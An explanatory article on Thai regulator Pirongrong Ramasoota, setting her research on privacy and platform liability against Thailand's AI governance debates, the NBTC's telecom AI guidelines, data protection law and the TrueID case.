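# Pirongrong Ramasoota on AI ethics and governance in Thailand and Southeast Asia

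## Who Pirongrong Ramasoota is and how Thailand governs AI

Pirongrong Ramasoota (พิรงรอง รามสูต) is a Thai communication scholar. Since April 2022 she has been a commissioner of the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC), which regulates Thailand's radio spectrum, telecom companies and broadcasters. She came to the commission from Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, where she taught and published on media regulation, free speech and the social effects of information technology. Her best-documented view on artificial intelligence is that it needs both ethical and legal limits.

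There is little evidence for that view. *Rising to the AI challenge* (Bangprapa, 2026), a feature in the English-language Bangkok Post, drew on conversations with politicians, regulators and academics. A caption summarised Pirongrong's position as "Ethical, legal limits needed". The wording is the newspaper's, and it doesn't specify which limits she wants, who should write them or what should happen to a company that crosses them. Her interviews and talks in Thai may well be more specific.

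Even so, the caption places her in an argument over whether faster adoption of AI or limits on it should come first. In the same feature Paradorn Prissananantakul, the minister who then oversaw Thailand's Digital Government Development Agency, pitched an "AI-first policy" and complained that many civil servants were too hesitant about the technology. Pirongrong was worried about the absence of limits. A government can act on both concerns at once, but it has to decide which takes priority, and businesses are not waiting. The Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance* reported that in 2024, 73.3% of Thai organisations had plans to adopt AI, nearly 20 percentage points more than a year earlier. Bangprapa calls Thailand a technology taker, a country that relies heavily on foreign platforms and expertise. Such a country has little say in how AI systems are built, so its main influence is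 through the rules it sets for their sale and use at home. Pirongrong has a vote on one of the bodies that write those rules.

### Her career and her seat

She earned her doctorate at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver on a Canadian government scholarship. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's undated profile, *Pirongrong Ramasoota*, she directed the Thai Media Policy Center, which studies media law and regulation at Chulalongkorn. She also served as a commissioner in tabling two laws for the sector she now regulates, Thailand's first public television law and its law on frequency allocation and communications regulation.

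Pirongrong was a vice president of Chulalongkorn from 2016 to 2020, according to *Pirongrong Ramasoota (Prof. Dr.)*, a profile from the International Institute of Communications (IIC), a policy forum for regulators and industry. She has also sat on the board of Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against surveillance. Her research funders include UNESCO, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Google, according to LIRNEasia, an Asian policy research organisation where she was a senior research fellow. LIRNEasia announced her move into government in *Senior Research Fellow appointed as Member of Thai National Broadcasting & Telecom Commission* (2021). Thailand's Senate confirmed her for the seven-member board in December 2021, four months before she took up the post.

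She was still a commissioner on 4 December 2026, when the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews reported a petition to the prime minister about her eligibility. The petitioner, a community-enterprise activist, wants the authorities to check a fee she allegedly received in 2023 for advising a research programme at Nakhon Pathom Rajabhat University, a state institution. NBTC law bars commissioners from certain outside posts, and she could lose her seat if she breached it. Someone had already taken the same matter to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Neither complaint had produced a public finding, and the petitioner said his request did not establish any breach of the law.

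The complaint relies on the same section of the law as a dispute over the eligibility of the commission's chairman, the physician Sarana Boonbaichaiyapruck. The committee that selects commissioners ruled Sarana ineligible, and Sarana sued to overturn the ruling. The Central Administrative Court dismissed the suit in September, holding that the prohibition covered paid medical work, Bangkokbiznews reported on 25 September. By then, 12 board meetings had collapsed and 233 items of business were waiting.

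In this dispute, Pirongrong and two other commissioners, Suphat and Thanapant, argued that four special meetings were lawful and had a quorum, and that the internal conflict must not hold back work in the public interest, Bangkokbiznews reported on 25 October. In early December, three board votes put Thanapant in the chair's place. Sarana insists that the chair's powers remain Sarana's, and a letter contesting the vote followed, the Thai news site Post Today reported on 6 December. The Constitutional Court is due to rule on the underlying law on 24 December.

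The deadlock affects AI governance because the board has to approve whatever the NBTC does next. The commission published its first AI guidelines for telecom companies on 2 July 2026, and the deadlock began at the end of that month. The board will struggle to turn the guidelines into anything stronger while it cannot hold a valid meeting.

### Soft law, binding law and risk-based rules

Thailand has no single AI statute. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), the state agency that drafts the country's AI guidelines, is also working on AI legislation. For now, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, each sector's existing laws govern the design and use of AI, alongside guidelines from several authorities.

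Soft law means guidelines, codes and principles that carry no legal penalty for ignoring them. A Thai example is the set of guidelines on generative AI that the digital economy ministry issued with the ETDA in 2024. Werner (2024, since updated) reports in *Thailand Unveils New Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative AI in Organizations* that the ETDA later ran workshops and training sessions in different sectors to try out the guidance. Companies are not legally required to attend the workshops or read the guidelines.

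Binding law means statutes and regulations that an authority or a court can enforce. Thailand's Computer-Related Crime Act already applies to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Publishing an altered image that embarrasses someone can bring up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 200,000 baht, according to The Star's *Anti-Fake News Centre warns AI deepfake images breach Thai law* (2026). Entering distorted or false data into a computer system can bring up to five years. As quoted by Thai PBS, the first offence covers images made or modified "by electronic or any other means", so a prosecutor doesn't need to show that AI was involved. This broad wording lets an older statute cover a new technique, but the law places no specific duties on the company that built the tool.

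Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The NBTC took this approach in its July guidelines, which Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Guidelines for Telecom Services* (2026) summarises. For example, a telecom company might need only light checks on software that predicts which mast needs repair, but heavier checks on software that decides which customers lose their service, because a mistake there directly affects a customer.

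"Risk-based" rules vary their demands from one use of AI to another, but they need not be strict or enforceable. The NBTC's guidelines, for example, are both risk-based and nonbinding. Soft law like this could supply the "ethical" limits that Pirongrong wants, according to the Bangkok Post caption, but guidelines alone are hard to reconcile with the "legal" ones. Four words in a caption are too few to establish how much binding law she has in mind or how soon she wants it.

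### Which agency does what

The NBTC's authority covers spectrum, telecommunications and electronic broadcasting. Its AI guidelines apply to telecom licence-holders and cover how a company organises responsibility for its AI, which ethical principles it should follow, how it should manage a system over its whole life, and how it should protect consumers. The guidelines are nonbinding, but licence-holders might take them seriously because they come from the body that supervises their licences. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, a bank that scores borrowers or a foreign firm that offers a chatbot does not come under the NBTC's authority merely because it uses AI. The guidelines are the commission's collective work, so they are not evidence of Pirongrong's own views on soft law.

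The NBTC also regulates broadcasting, where thinking about AI is at an earlier stage. พึ่งเงิน, an employee of the NBTC's office, studied how Thailand might regulate AI newsreaders on television in *แนวทางการกำกับดูแลผู้ประกาศข่าว AI (Artificial Intelligence) ในรายการโทรทัศน์*. พึ่งเงิน compares the European Union's approach with that of Thailand's National Press Council and with the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, and proposes an approach for Thai programmes. The paper is staff research and does not bind broadcasters.

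The commission may also be moving to regulate the infrastructure that AI runs on. According to the Tech for Good Institute's *Governing Frontier Technologies in Thailand*, the NBTC has indicated that it is preparing a framework for data centre operators, possibly with limits on foreign ownership. That would give it influence over where AI systems run, but not authority over what they do.

The ETDA, which works across sectors, has proposed a four-tier scheme for AI governance, described in the Bangkok Post. One tier covers cooperation with other countries and the adoption of UNESCO's principles. Another leaves policy in each field to that field's own regulator, such as the NBTC in telecoms. A third gives companies practical tools. The ETDA has already published AI governance guidelines for executives and for organisations that use generative AI, and it plans up to 50 guidelines, tools and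 checklists on matters such as procurement and job redesign. A telecom regulator knows telecom networks better than a general AI office would, but relying on separate regulators makes protection depend on how active each one is. The NBTC spent much of the second half of 2026 unable to hold a board meeting that everyone accepted as valid.

The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society oversees the ETDA and handles national digital policy. In July 2022, the cabinet approved a national AI strategy for 2022 to 2027. The first of its five pillars is social, ethical, legal and regulatory readiness. The Personal Data Protection Committee, Thailand's data protection authority, regulates only the handling of personal data, but does so across industries, covering telecom companies, schools and shops. The National Cyber Security Agency also issues guidelines that apply across industries.

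If a mobile operator replaces its call centre with an AI system that recognises customers by their voices, the NBTC's guidelines cover its use of the system because it holds a telecom licence. The ETDA's material can help the operator's managers buy and supervise the product. The data protection authority can investigate how the operator obtained and stored the voice recordings. If a criminal steals the recordings and publishes a humiliating fake of a customer, the police can use the Computer-Related Crime Act. Of these four sources of rules, only the NBTC's guidelines and the ETDA's material deal with AI by name, and they carry no penalties, unlike the data protection and computer crime laws.

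### What the data protection law requires

The Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 (PDPA) is the binding law most likely to affect an ordinary organisation that uses AI. It allows an organisation to process personal data with the person's consent or on other grounds, such as performing a contract with the person, meeting a legal duty, or pursuing a legitimate interest that the person's basic rights do not outweigh. Thai PBS summarises the Act as a ban on using someone's face, name or voice without consent, which describes the typical deepfake case well enough but omits the other grounds available to businesses.

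If the same mobile operator wants to train a model on call records to predict which customers will leave, it must first identify its legal ground. It must tell customers what it collects, for what purpose and for how long, and it cannot reuse billing data for an unrelated purpose without telling them. Voiceprints and other biometric data count as sensitive and usually require explicit consent. The operator must keep the data secure and notify the authority of a breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Customers can ask for a copy of their data, object to some uses and, in certain circumstances, demand deletion. Violations can lead to compensation claims and administrative fines of up to five million baht.

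Developers of AI systems have more of this exposure than most companies. They need enormous amounts of data from many sources and people, and they have to collect all of it lawfully, as Tilleke & Gibbins point out in a discussion of Southeast Asia generally. Deletion is especially difficult for them because removing a record's influence from a trained model is much harder than removing the record from a database, and the Act has no provision written specifically for this problem.

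The PDPA also has wider gaps. It governs only personal data, so a system trained on anonymous records or machine readings can fall outside it altogether. It does not impose a general duty to test an AI system for accuracy or bias before release. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, but the Thai Act has no equivalent. A lender could therefore have a sound legal ground, a clear privacy notice and good security, and still turn applicants down with a model that nobody has checked. The Act also exempts private household activity and the work of state agencies responsible for national security, which leaves some of the most intrusive uses of facial recognition outside its ordinary rules.

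Intellectual property law and the Computer-Related Crime Act can also support claims over privacy violations or personal damage, the Bangkok Post notes, but only after the harm has occurred. Some rules apply earlier. Tilleke & Gibbins describes new disclosure and warning requirements for advertising, and advises businesses that use AI in their marketing to build them into contracts and creative work. Regulators in some sectors, including healthcare, are considering their own AI rules, along with possible restrictions on children's use.

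## Her research on online privacy, platform liability and streaming services

Pirongrong studied surveillance and censorship in Thailand for more than two decades before she became a regulator. She began with government databases, publishing a case study of the state's Population Information Network in 1998, and in 2000 she finished a doctoral dissertation on state surveillance from 1358 to 1997. The CV she wrote as Pirongrong Ramasoota Rananand also lists work on internet censorship, community radio and online game addiction. None of the titles on it mentions AI. Most of her internet research is about who may collect information on people and who is responsible for what people say online. From 2012 she sat on the content, community radio and self-regulation boards of the NBTC, the commission she later joined.

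### Privacy in a surveillance state

*Privacy rights and protection* (2005), an article in the journal Ethics and Information Technology, describes the legal right to privacy as a recent import into Thailand. Human rights gained legal recognition there only in 1999, and the strength of traditional culture kept public awareness of privacy rights low. Pirongrong put more of the blame on the state. In her chapter *Information Privacy in a Surveillance State* (2007), she wrote that privacy was arguably emerging as an ethic in Thailand, but that the state's long habit of surveillance was a major obstacle to it. She also wrote that "being private" in traditional Thailand applied mainly to the space a family shares, and much less to the individual.

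The two explanations suggest different remedies. Public education might do as much as a statute if culture is the main obstacle. But if the main obstacle is the state, a privacy law that exempts security agencies, as the PDPA later did, would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Pirongrong and S. Panichpapiboon, a lecturer at the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce, then measured the public's awareness of privacy on and off the internet and asked leaders of civil organisations for their views. They published their findings in English in 2014 as *Online Privacy in Thailand*, in the Journal of Law, Information and Science. Online, awareness varied with sex, age, education, and how often and how long people had used the internet. Offline, people were highly aware of privacy when they voted, when the police intruded and when their physical privacy was at stake. They were much less aware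 of it when companies processed their personal data or when the state introduced a surveillance measure such as the smart identity card.

People were therefore more aware of the privacy risk when a police officer came to their door than when their details were stored in a database. Pirongrong and Panichpapiboon thought this mattered for legislation because public awareness helps a country draft and enforce a privacy law. One objection is that a right shouldn't depend on whether people know they have it. Low awareness could also be a reason to rely less on consent, since someone who sees no danger in a company's database is likely to agree to whatever its form asks.

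The civil-society leaders all said that the internet had made privacy harder to protect. They said social networks had worn away the line between public and private, and that people who published something permanently lost the power to limit its spread. Their comments were about social networks, but it is reasonable to infer that the same holds for personal data in a trained AI model.

### How the Computer-Related Crime Act reaches platforms

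Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of a platform or internet provider for what its users post. *Governance of Online Intermediaries* (Gasser and Schulz, 2015) compares how seven countries and the European Union handle it, and Pirongrong wrote the case study on Thailand.

Her main subject was the Computer-Related Crime Act, which an interim legislature passed in 2007, after the military coup of the previous year. Section 14, as it then stood, made it a crime to put four kinds of material into a computer system:

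- false data likely to harm another person or the public
- false data likely to damage national security or cause panic
- data that breaches the national security provisions of the Criminal Code
- pornography that the public can access

Offenders and anyone who forwarded the material faced up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 baht. Section 15 extended the same penalty to a service provider who "intentionally supports or gives consent to" the offence on a system under its control.

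Pirongrong objected that Section 15 treated all providers alike, giving a company that only carried internet traffic the same liability as one that ran a discussion forum. She also regretted that no ministerial order explained what counted as false information, or how long a provider had to remove a post after a warning. A forum owner who left an illegal comment up over a weekend couldn't know whether a court would treat the delay as consent.

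She knew of only one prosecution. In September 2010 police arrested Chiranuch Premchaiporn, who moderated the web forum of Prachatai, a left-leaning online newspaper, over ten comments they considered insulting to the royal family. By Pirongrong's account, the charges combined Section 15 with lèse majesté, the crime of defaming the monarchy. The forum had become extremely busy after the crackdown on "red-shirt" protesters that May, and Chiranuch said there were too many posts to keep up with. Staff deleted most of the ten comments after the police complained, but one stayed up for 20 days.

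In 2012 the Criminal Court accepted that it would be unfair to expect a web operator to delete posts pre-emptively, but it treated the 20-day delay as consent. It gave Chiranuch a suspended eight-month sentence and a 20,000-baht fine. Prachatai closed its forum because it couldn't afford to monitor it 24 hours a day.

After the verdict, other operators knew that 20 days was too long but not how quickly they had to act, so the safest response was to delete anything doubtful at once. Gasser and Schulz noticed a similar incentive in South Korea, where a company that wants to avoid liability has good reason to remove a post after a complaint, even if the post is legal.

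Pirongrong also reported that the number of web addresses blocked by court order rose from two in 2007 to over 74,000 in 2012. The report she cited came out in 2010, so either the 2012 date or the citation must be wrong.

### What Thai providers told her

To find out how the law worked in practice, Pirongrong interviewed Thai internet businesses between April and June 2014. The sample was small. She gave a total of 20, but her breakdown of five network operators, four access providers and 12 content providers adds up to 21. She tried to include the big American platforms but failed. A coup took place on 22 May, in the middle of the fieldwork. The junta ordered internet providers to a meeting at the NBTC's offices the next day, and people interviewed after that may have chosen their words carefully, even with a promise of anonymity.

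Most of the businesses said that the burden of Section 15 was acceptable in ordinary times, which makes the study harder to use against the law. But about two access providers disliked paying to store traffic logs for 90 days, and at least five businesses needed specialised staff to look for illegal content. Many thought prison was too harsh a penalty for what was often an oversight.

Network and access providers mostly blocked pages when a court ordered them to, and all but one declined to filter on their own judgement. The content providers had never received a court order to block anything. But eight of the 19 businesses that answered the question about filtering content themselves said they did so frequently or always, and the ones Pirongrong identified were news sites, forums and other content businesses. They usually did this to lower the risk of a lawsuit.

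Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful speech because they fear the consequences. Some of the filtering was due to worries about copyright and defamation claims. But insults to the monarchy topped the list of removed material for every type of provider, which suggests that criminal law was a large part of the reason. Pirongrong had made a related argument with two colleagues at Chulalongkorn. *Debunking Intermediary Censorship Framework in Social Media via a Content Retrieval* (Navanopparatskul, Sinthupinyo and Ramasoota, 2017), a chapter that shares its title with their 2013 journal article, traced self-censorship by providers to the pressure to control "harmful or problematic" content as well as illegal content.

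Only about half of the businesses published their content rules, and very few let users appeal against a removal. Just one discussion forum routinely warned users before deleting a post and explained why.

After the coup, two online newspapers and a web portal closed their comment sections. One forum deleted more political posts than ever, and its users became reluctant to write them. Large network operators were affected least, because they already had a system for blocking pages and only had to block more. Pirongrong concluded that control had shifted from punishing providers after publication to surveillance and censorship beforehand.

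She attributed the network operators' calm to their history. Many were state enterprises, or private companies that had grown rich on government concessions, and they needed NBTC licences to operate. She called them "disciplined partners with the state". That history is one more reason to expect telecom companies to follow the NBTC's nonbinding AI guidelines, although this is an inference that she has not drawn herself.

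### Who should answer for a post

In the case study, Pirongrong reported other people's proposals for reform but did not put forward a list of her own. The most detailed came from the Thai Netizen Network, which campaigns for internet freedom. It wanted to exempt companies that only carry traffic from liability, and to make everyone else's liability depend on how close they are to the content. Blocking would be temporary and require a court order, and the provider would have to display the order's number. Some of the businesses she interviewed asked for a systematic way of proving intent, or for something like the American copyright system, which protects a platform that removes material after a valid complaint.

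The proposal to base liability on closeness to the content addresses Pirongrong's criticism that Section 15 treats all providers alike, but it fits less well with her interviews. It would exempt network and access providers, although the large network operators were already coping best. Forums and news sites, which she found most exposed and least able to pay for monitoring, would remain liable, so this reform alone would not have saved Prachatai's forum. Borrowing from American copyright law also has a drawback, because that system deals mainly with disputes between private parties, whereas most of the difficult cases that content providers described to Pirongrong began with a demand from the state.

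Some of the content providers defended liability, comparing a website to a rented building whose landlord has to make sure that the tenants don't break the law. They thought this duty was more important online because material is so easy to copy and share. Pirongrong reported the argument without answering it directly. The comparison seems weakest for a forum that receives posts faster than its staff can read them. EFF, the American digital rights group, rejects the idea that websites have such a duty. It argues that the person who posts unlawful material should be penalized, not the website, and that only a court should decide whether a post is unlawful.

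Pirongrong raised another objection herself, that a single prosecution in seven years doesn't look like repression, and agreed that it sounded lenient. She answered that the wording of Section 15 may be enough to frighten providers, and that the authorities had little reason to prosecute large operators because they were already cooperating. She suspected that Prachatai, a dissident publication with few allies in the mainstream press, had served as an example to the rest. Her explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, because it would fit many prosecutions as well as it fits few. The closed comment sections are better evidence, though they followed a coup and can't be attributed to Section 15 alone.

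Pirongrong was writing about posts by human users. Applying the same reasoning to AI might mean distinguishing a model's developer from the business that offers it to customers, and asking which had more control over a harmful answer. The analogy is limited because a chatbot composes its own text and there may be no user who is the original speaker.

Thailand has since filled one of the gaps she identified by setting deadlines for removing content. Parliament amended the Act, and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2017* (2017) warned that the new procedure for complaints and removals could lead providers to take down more content. In 2017, the digital economy ministry gave providers seven days to remove false information, three days for pornography and 24 hours for national security content. A ministerial decree replaced those rules on 25 December 2022. According to the Manushya Foundation,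 a human rights group that condemned the decree, platforms now have between 24 hours and a few days to respond to a complaint. Operators no longer have to guess what a court would consider too slow, but they have very little time to check whether a complaint is justified.

The failure to distinguish between types of provider has lasted longer. In *General Monitoring Obligations in Thailand*, Leankattava still criticises the Act for making providers monitor content proactively. Leankattava proposes a "mere conduit" principle, which would protect companies that only transmit other people's data, and wants takedown requests handled case by case.

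### Streaming and the case for new rules

The IIC also lists the regulation of "over-the-top" (OTT) services among Pirongrong's research subjects, but does not give her conclusions. OTT services, such as Netflix and YouTube, reach viewers over the open internet and bypass the broadcasting system. Regulators have to decide whether such services need their own rules or whether existing rules are enough.

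The NBTC had trouble with this question before she became a commissioner. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Regulatory Regime Surrounding OTT Content and Operators*, the commission tried to regulate OTT services in 2017 but never fully carried out the plan. It raised the idea again in early 2019 and met a widespread public backlash. After that, no agency had specific authority over the services, although their content still had to comply with Thailand's general laws.

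The internet industry argued against a single set of OTT rules. *Video OTT in Thailand* (2018), a report by the Asia Internet Coalition and Thammasat University, pointed out that the term also covers messaging, payments, online shopping and transport, and that rules made for video or telecoms might not suit them. The coalition speaks for companies that stood to be regulated, but its point is fair and resembles Pirongrong's complaint that Section 15 imposed one rule on very different businesses. Still, the argument supports separate rules rather than no rules. A payment app and a film service can each need regulation for different reasons, and a broadcaster that competes with Netflix can reasonably ask why only one of them needs a licence.

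## Ethics guidelines or binding law for AI in Thailand

The Bangkok Post's caption for Pirongrong was "Ethical, legal limits needed". Thailand has had a national AI ethics guideline since 2021, but it is still drafting the AI law it began in 2022.

In the same January 2026 feature, Paradorn bases his "AI-first policy" on a different complaint. Bangprapa quotes him as saying that the civil service's problem is "not really about budgets or technology" but about understanding and mindset. He also argued that clear political direction was critical. The two positions clash less than the captions suggest. An official may avoid a chatbot because nobody has said what information can go into it or who answers for a mistake, and a clear rule would help that official more than encouragement would. The positions do clash when complying with a limit takes time or money, for example if an agency must test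 a system for bias before launching it.

By August 2026 the push for adoption had reached the general public. The TH-AI Passport scheme offered people free use of professional-grade AI, and the Thailand Consumers Council listed six rights to check before signing up, Bangkokbiznews reported on 24 August. The council warned that users would be giving up data in return for the free AI. It told applicants to find out what the scheme collects, who receives it and how long it is kept, especially uploaded files and chat histories. Applicants have to make these checks themselves, and Pirongrong's survey with Panichpapiboon, which found Thais much less aware of privacy when companies processed their data, is a reason to doubt that many will.

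### From an ethics code to draft laws

The digital economy ministry drafted the national ethics guideline in 2019, and the cabinet endorsed it two years later. Companies face no penalty for ignoring its six principles: competitiveness and sustainable development; compliance with law, ethics and international standards; transparency and accountability; security and privacy; fairness; and reliability.

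The first binding proposal came in 2022, when the ministry's policy office published a draft royal decree on businesses that use AI. It was structured like the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation. It would have banned a few uses, placed duties on high-risk ones and required disclosure for lower-risk systems such as chatbots. In 2023 the ETDA put forward a draft act that aimed instead to promote AI innovation. One of its main tools was the sandbox, which lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed.

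The Asian Development Bank article *Navigating Thailand’s AI Law Development Crossroads* presents this as a choice between regulation and innovation that the government had not finally made. But the National AI Committee had already shown a preference at a 2022 meeting, where its officials resolved that Thailand should encourage AI innovation and keep regulation flexible enough not to hold back progress. By contrast, another part of the government published a European-style decree that year.

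In mid-2025 the ETDA consulted the public on draft principles that combined the two approaches. The principles left each sector's regulator to draw up its own list of banned or high-risk uses, which would make the NBTC responsible for the telecom list. Suppliers of high-risk systems would have to manage the risks and report serious incidents, and organisations using those systems would have to make sure a person could oversee them.

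The law could therefore pass and still protect nobody in a sector until that sector's regulator acts. The Tech for Good Institute reports a suggestion that industry, civil society and technical experts should help develop the risk classes. Their involvement would make the lists better informed, but the lists would probably take longer to produce.

In *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Netipatalachoochote (2025) compared the Thai approach with the European one. Both relied on research and consultation, but Thailand put more emphasis on business growth and had fewer safeguards for fundamental rights. The difference was clearest in the duties for high-risk systems. Netipatalachoochote recommended borrowing parts of the European approach. A Bangkok Post editorial, *AI has potential, but care needed*, asked whether the AI law would supersede the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA)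 and, if so, whether that would be fair to consumers. This matters because the PDPA is the strongest protection most people now have against an AI system misusing their data. The newspaper wanted several public hearings and did not want the bill rushed.

In March 2026, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Comprehensive Policy* described Thailand's first unified AI legislation as still being drafted, and the ETDA was still working on it in July.

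Some of the same protections could take effect sooner through platform regulation. Tilleke & Gibbins reports that in August 2026 the ETDA began consulting on new duties for digital platforms under a 2022 royal decree. Platforms would have to label AI-generated content and give users who are significantly affected by an automated decision an explanation, a human review and a chance to contest it. The ETDA may change these preliminary proposals after the consultation.

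Several of the ETDA's proposals address problems that Pirongrong found in her 2014 interviews, such as the lack of appeals against removals. Platforms would review complaints case by case, explain each removal and run an internal appeals channel. She has no documented role in the proposals, but her research is good evidence of the need for them.

### The NBTC's guidelines for telecom companies

The NBTC's guidelines of 2 July 2026 cover a licence-holder's AI only when the company uses it to provide its licensed services. They cover a mobile operator's system for routing calls, but presumably not the software it uses to screen job applicants.

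The NBTC's six principles are close to those of the national ethics guideline. The NBTC separated transparency from accountability and dropped competitiveness, which makes sense for a body that supervises companies rather than promoting them. Under the fairness principle, training data should be diverse and representative, and the NBTC recommends testing for bias. Under transparency, a company should be able to explain how it uses AI and which factors drive a decision, although how much it tells customers can depend on the risk. It should also keep records of how the system was designed so that someone can investigate problems.

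The guidelines then cover six stages of a system's life: design, data preparation, model building, deployment, monitoring and retirement. Before development starts, the company should analyse the risks and check any outside supplier. Later it should test the system for reliability and fairness and make sure people can oversee it. Each company should also set up committees or name responsible officers for both policy and daily operations.

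Customers would notice fewer measures. A company should tell them when they are dealing with a chatbot or voicebot, warn them when an AI recommendation may affect their decision, let them switch to a human agent and keep a channel open for complaints.

One part of the guidelines could become legally enforceable without any action by the NBTC. Under the guidelines, licence-holders should write their AI suppliers' responsibilities into service agreements, which are binding contracts once signed. A phone company could then enforce duties on testing and data quality against a software vendor, even though its own customers cannot enforce the guidelines against it.

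### A refused phone contract

A hypothetical case shows how much these rules would help a customer. A woman applies for a phone contract, and the company's AI system refuses her because it mistook someone else's unpaid bills for hers.

Under the guidelines, the company should tell her which factors led to the refusal, let her speak to a person and accept her complaint. If it does none of this, she can't sue it for breaching the guidelines. Even a company that follows them closely might connect her to an agent who can't reverse the decision. The switch to a human agent is a standard for communicating with customers, which is weaker than a right to have a person decide the case again.

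The PDPA gives her more recourse. She can demand a copy of the data the company holds on her and insist that it correct the mistake. If the company refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority, and she can claim compensation if she proves that the violation harmed her. Because the error here is in the data, correcting it would probably get her the contract.

But suppose the data is accurate, and the system turns her down because people in her district have often paid late. She then has nothing to correct, but she needs to know why the system refused her, and she needs someone with the authority to judge her on her own record. The PDPA gives her no specific right to either.

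An AI law based on the 2025 principles might help her, but only if the NBTC had listed decisions about customer contracts as high-risk. The ETDA's platform proposals contain the rights she needs, but they cover five types of digital platform service, and a phone company selling its own contracts may not fall under any of them. For now she would depend on the company's goodwill, or on its wish to stay on good terms with the NBTC.

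### The case for guidelines

Speed is the easiest advantage of guidelines to document. The NBTC held a focus group on its draft on 26 November 2025, according to the references in *AI Regulatory Framework in Telecommunications Under the NBTC’s supervision*, and published the final guidelines seven months later, while the AI law has taken more than four years so far. Guidelines are also easier to revise, which is valuable when the technology changes every few months.

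Binding instruments can be adopted quickly, however. On 5 August 2026 the cabinet approved a regulation creating a national committee on data centres, and the Government Gazette published it eight days later. Setting up a committee is much easier than imposing duties on businesses, but the example suggests that disagreement over the AI law's purpose has caused at least part of the delay.

The National AI Committee's argument was about innovation. A roundtable report on Thailand from AI Singapore (AISG), Singapore's national AI programme, leans towards a similar view. AISG (2026) calls the choice between an AI-specific law and a sector-by-sector approach critical and recommends staying flexible as the technology and foreign rules develop. It also hopes that Thais will come to accept AI as an opportunity rather than a threat.

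The argument that strict law would hold back innovation is weaker in a country that mostly uses technology developed elsewhere. Bangprapa reports that many Thais have adopted AI but few have built products for local needs. A strict law would therefore apply mostly to foreign systems and the Thai companies that buy them. Supporters of flexibility could answer that Thailand's few local developers are fragile, and that the cost of legal advice would hurt them far more than it would hurt an American supplier.

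Pirongrong's research supports that answer. Prachatai closed its forum because of the cost of monitoring it, while the large network operators coped best. Compliance costs are therefore a good reason to regulate a three-person start-up lightly, but not to exempt a national phone company, which already has lawyers and a compliance department.

### The case for binding law

The main argument for binding law is that the customer in the example has no way to make the company reconsider. Guidelines are also least effective for the companies that most need them, since a careful company would probably have tested its system anyway.

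Like Netipatalachoochote, who called for borrowing from European law, some Thai news organisations want AI regulated by law. In June 2025 a group that included the National Press Council, the Thai Journalists Association and the broadcaster Thai PBS asked governments to prepare for legal oversight of AI or to widen existing laws. COFACT Thailand's *Summary of Proposals for the UNESCO Global Forum* (2025) lists the group's requests. The group wanted experts from each field to help identify high-risk uses, and it wanted priority for copyright law, which would benefit its members as news producers. Chulalongkorn's Faculty of Communication Arts joined the group, but Pirongrong had left the university by then, so the proposals can't be attributed to her.

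Widening existing laws deserves more attention than it gets. A short amendment to the PDPA could give people in every industry a right to an explanation and a human review of automated decisions. Lawmakers would not have to define AI or list its dangerous uses, two tasks that can delay a general AI law. But the amendment would do little about systems that harm people without using their personal data.

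Guidelines and law can also work together, as they do in Thai insurance. In July 2026 the Office of the Insurance Commission introduced guidelines on what influencers may say about insurance without a licence. The guidelines explain the legal limits, and an influencer who exceeds them can face legal action under the insurance Acts. A disclaimer that a post is "not a recommendation to buy insurance" offers no protection if the office considers the post personal advice. The PDPA and the computer crime law can similarly support the NBTC's guidelines when an AI system misuses data or produces illegal content, but no such statute supports them in cases of unfair or unexplained refusal.

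The phrase "ethical, legal limits" seems most naturally to describe a combination like this, though the caption alone can't confirm that Pirongrong means it. Her work on the Computer-Related Crime Act suggests what she might object to in an AI law. She criticised Section 15 for treating all kinds of providers alike, and she objected to the lack of any official explanation of what counted as false information. An AI law could repeat these mistakes by giving a model's developer and a shop that uses the model the same duties, or by punishing "harmful" output without defining it.

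Binding rules also need an authority that can enforce them, and the NBTC is a discouraging example. In October 2026 Pirongrong and two fellow commissioners urged the commission's acting secretary-general, Trairat Viriyasirikul, to carry out resolutions that the board had passed at its disputed special meetings. They said he had declined to attend, and they worried that staff who had helped with the meetings might be disciplined, Bangkokbiznews reported. The same office would have to enforce an AI rule with heavy fines. But this is a reason to repair the commission, and it applies to guidelines too, because companies follow them partly out of respect for the regulator.

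### The TrueID case

Pirongrong has herself regulated a new technology before the rules were ready. In February 2025 the Central Criminal Court for Corruption and Misconduct Cases convicted her of dereliction of duty under Section 157 of the Criminal Code over a 2023 notice about the streaming platform TrueID, and sentenced her to two years in prison. She maintains that she was doing her duty to protect consumers. The court released her on bail while she appealed, and no appeal ruling appears to have been reported.

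The case began when viewers complained that TrueID was showing advertisements on digital TV channels, a practice the NBTC forbids on other platforms, according to Thai PBS World's *Court sentences Pirongrong to two years in prison*. Pirongrong chaired the broadcasting subcommittee. Bangkok Post's *Broadcast regulator given jail term over dispute with True* reports that she had an official notify 127 broadcasters that TrueID's operator, True Digital, was not permitted to run an over-the-top service. The notice also reminded them that platforms must carry free-to-air channels without inserting advertisements. True Digital replied that it didn't need permission because the NBTC had not yet issued any rules for such services, and that the notice had damaged its reputation and its partnerships with broadcasters.

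The unclear law doesn't fully explain the conviction. The court found that Pirongrong had intended to harm the company, and The Nation's *NBTC commissioner jailed for abuse of authority against TrueID* (2025) reports that the court found the warning letter was meant to "topple a telecom giant". A clear rule would not have resolved an accusation about motive, but it would have settled whether TrueID needed permission, and the notice might then have been routine.

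The notice imposed no fine and was not sent to True Digital, so even mild regulation carried serious legal risk for the regulator. An NBTC commissioner who warned the public about a phone company's unfair AI system could run a similar risk, because the company could reply that it had broken no binding rule. Officials who see that risk may stay silent. Prachatai English reported that several parties saw the conviction as a threat to media consumers' rights.

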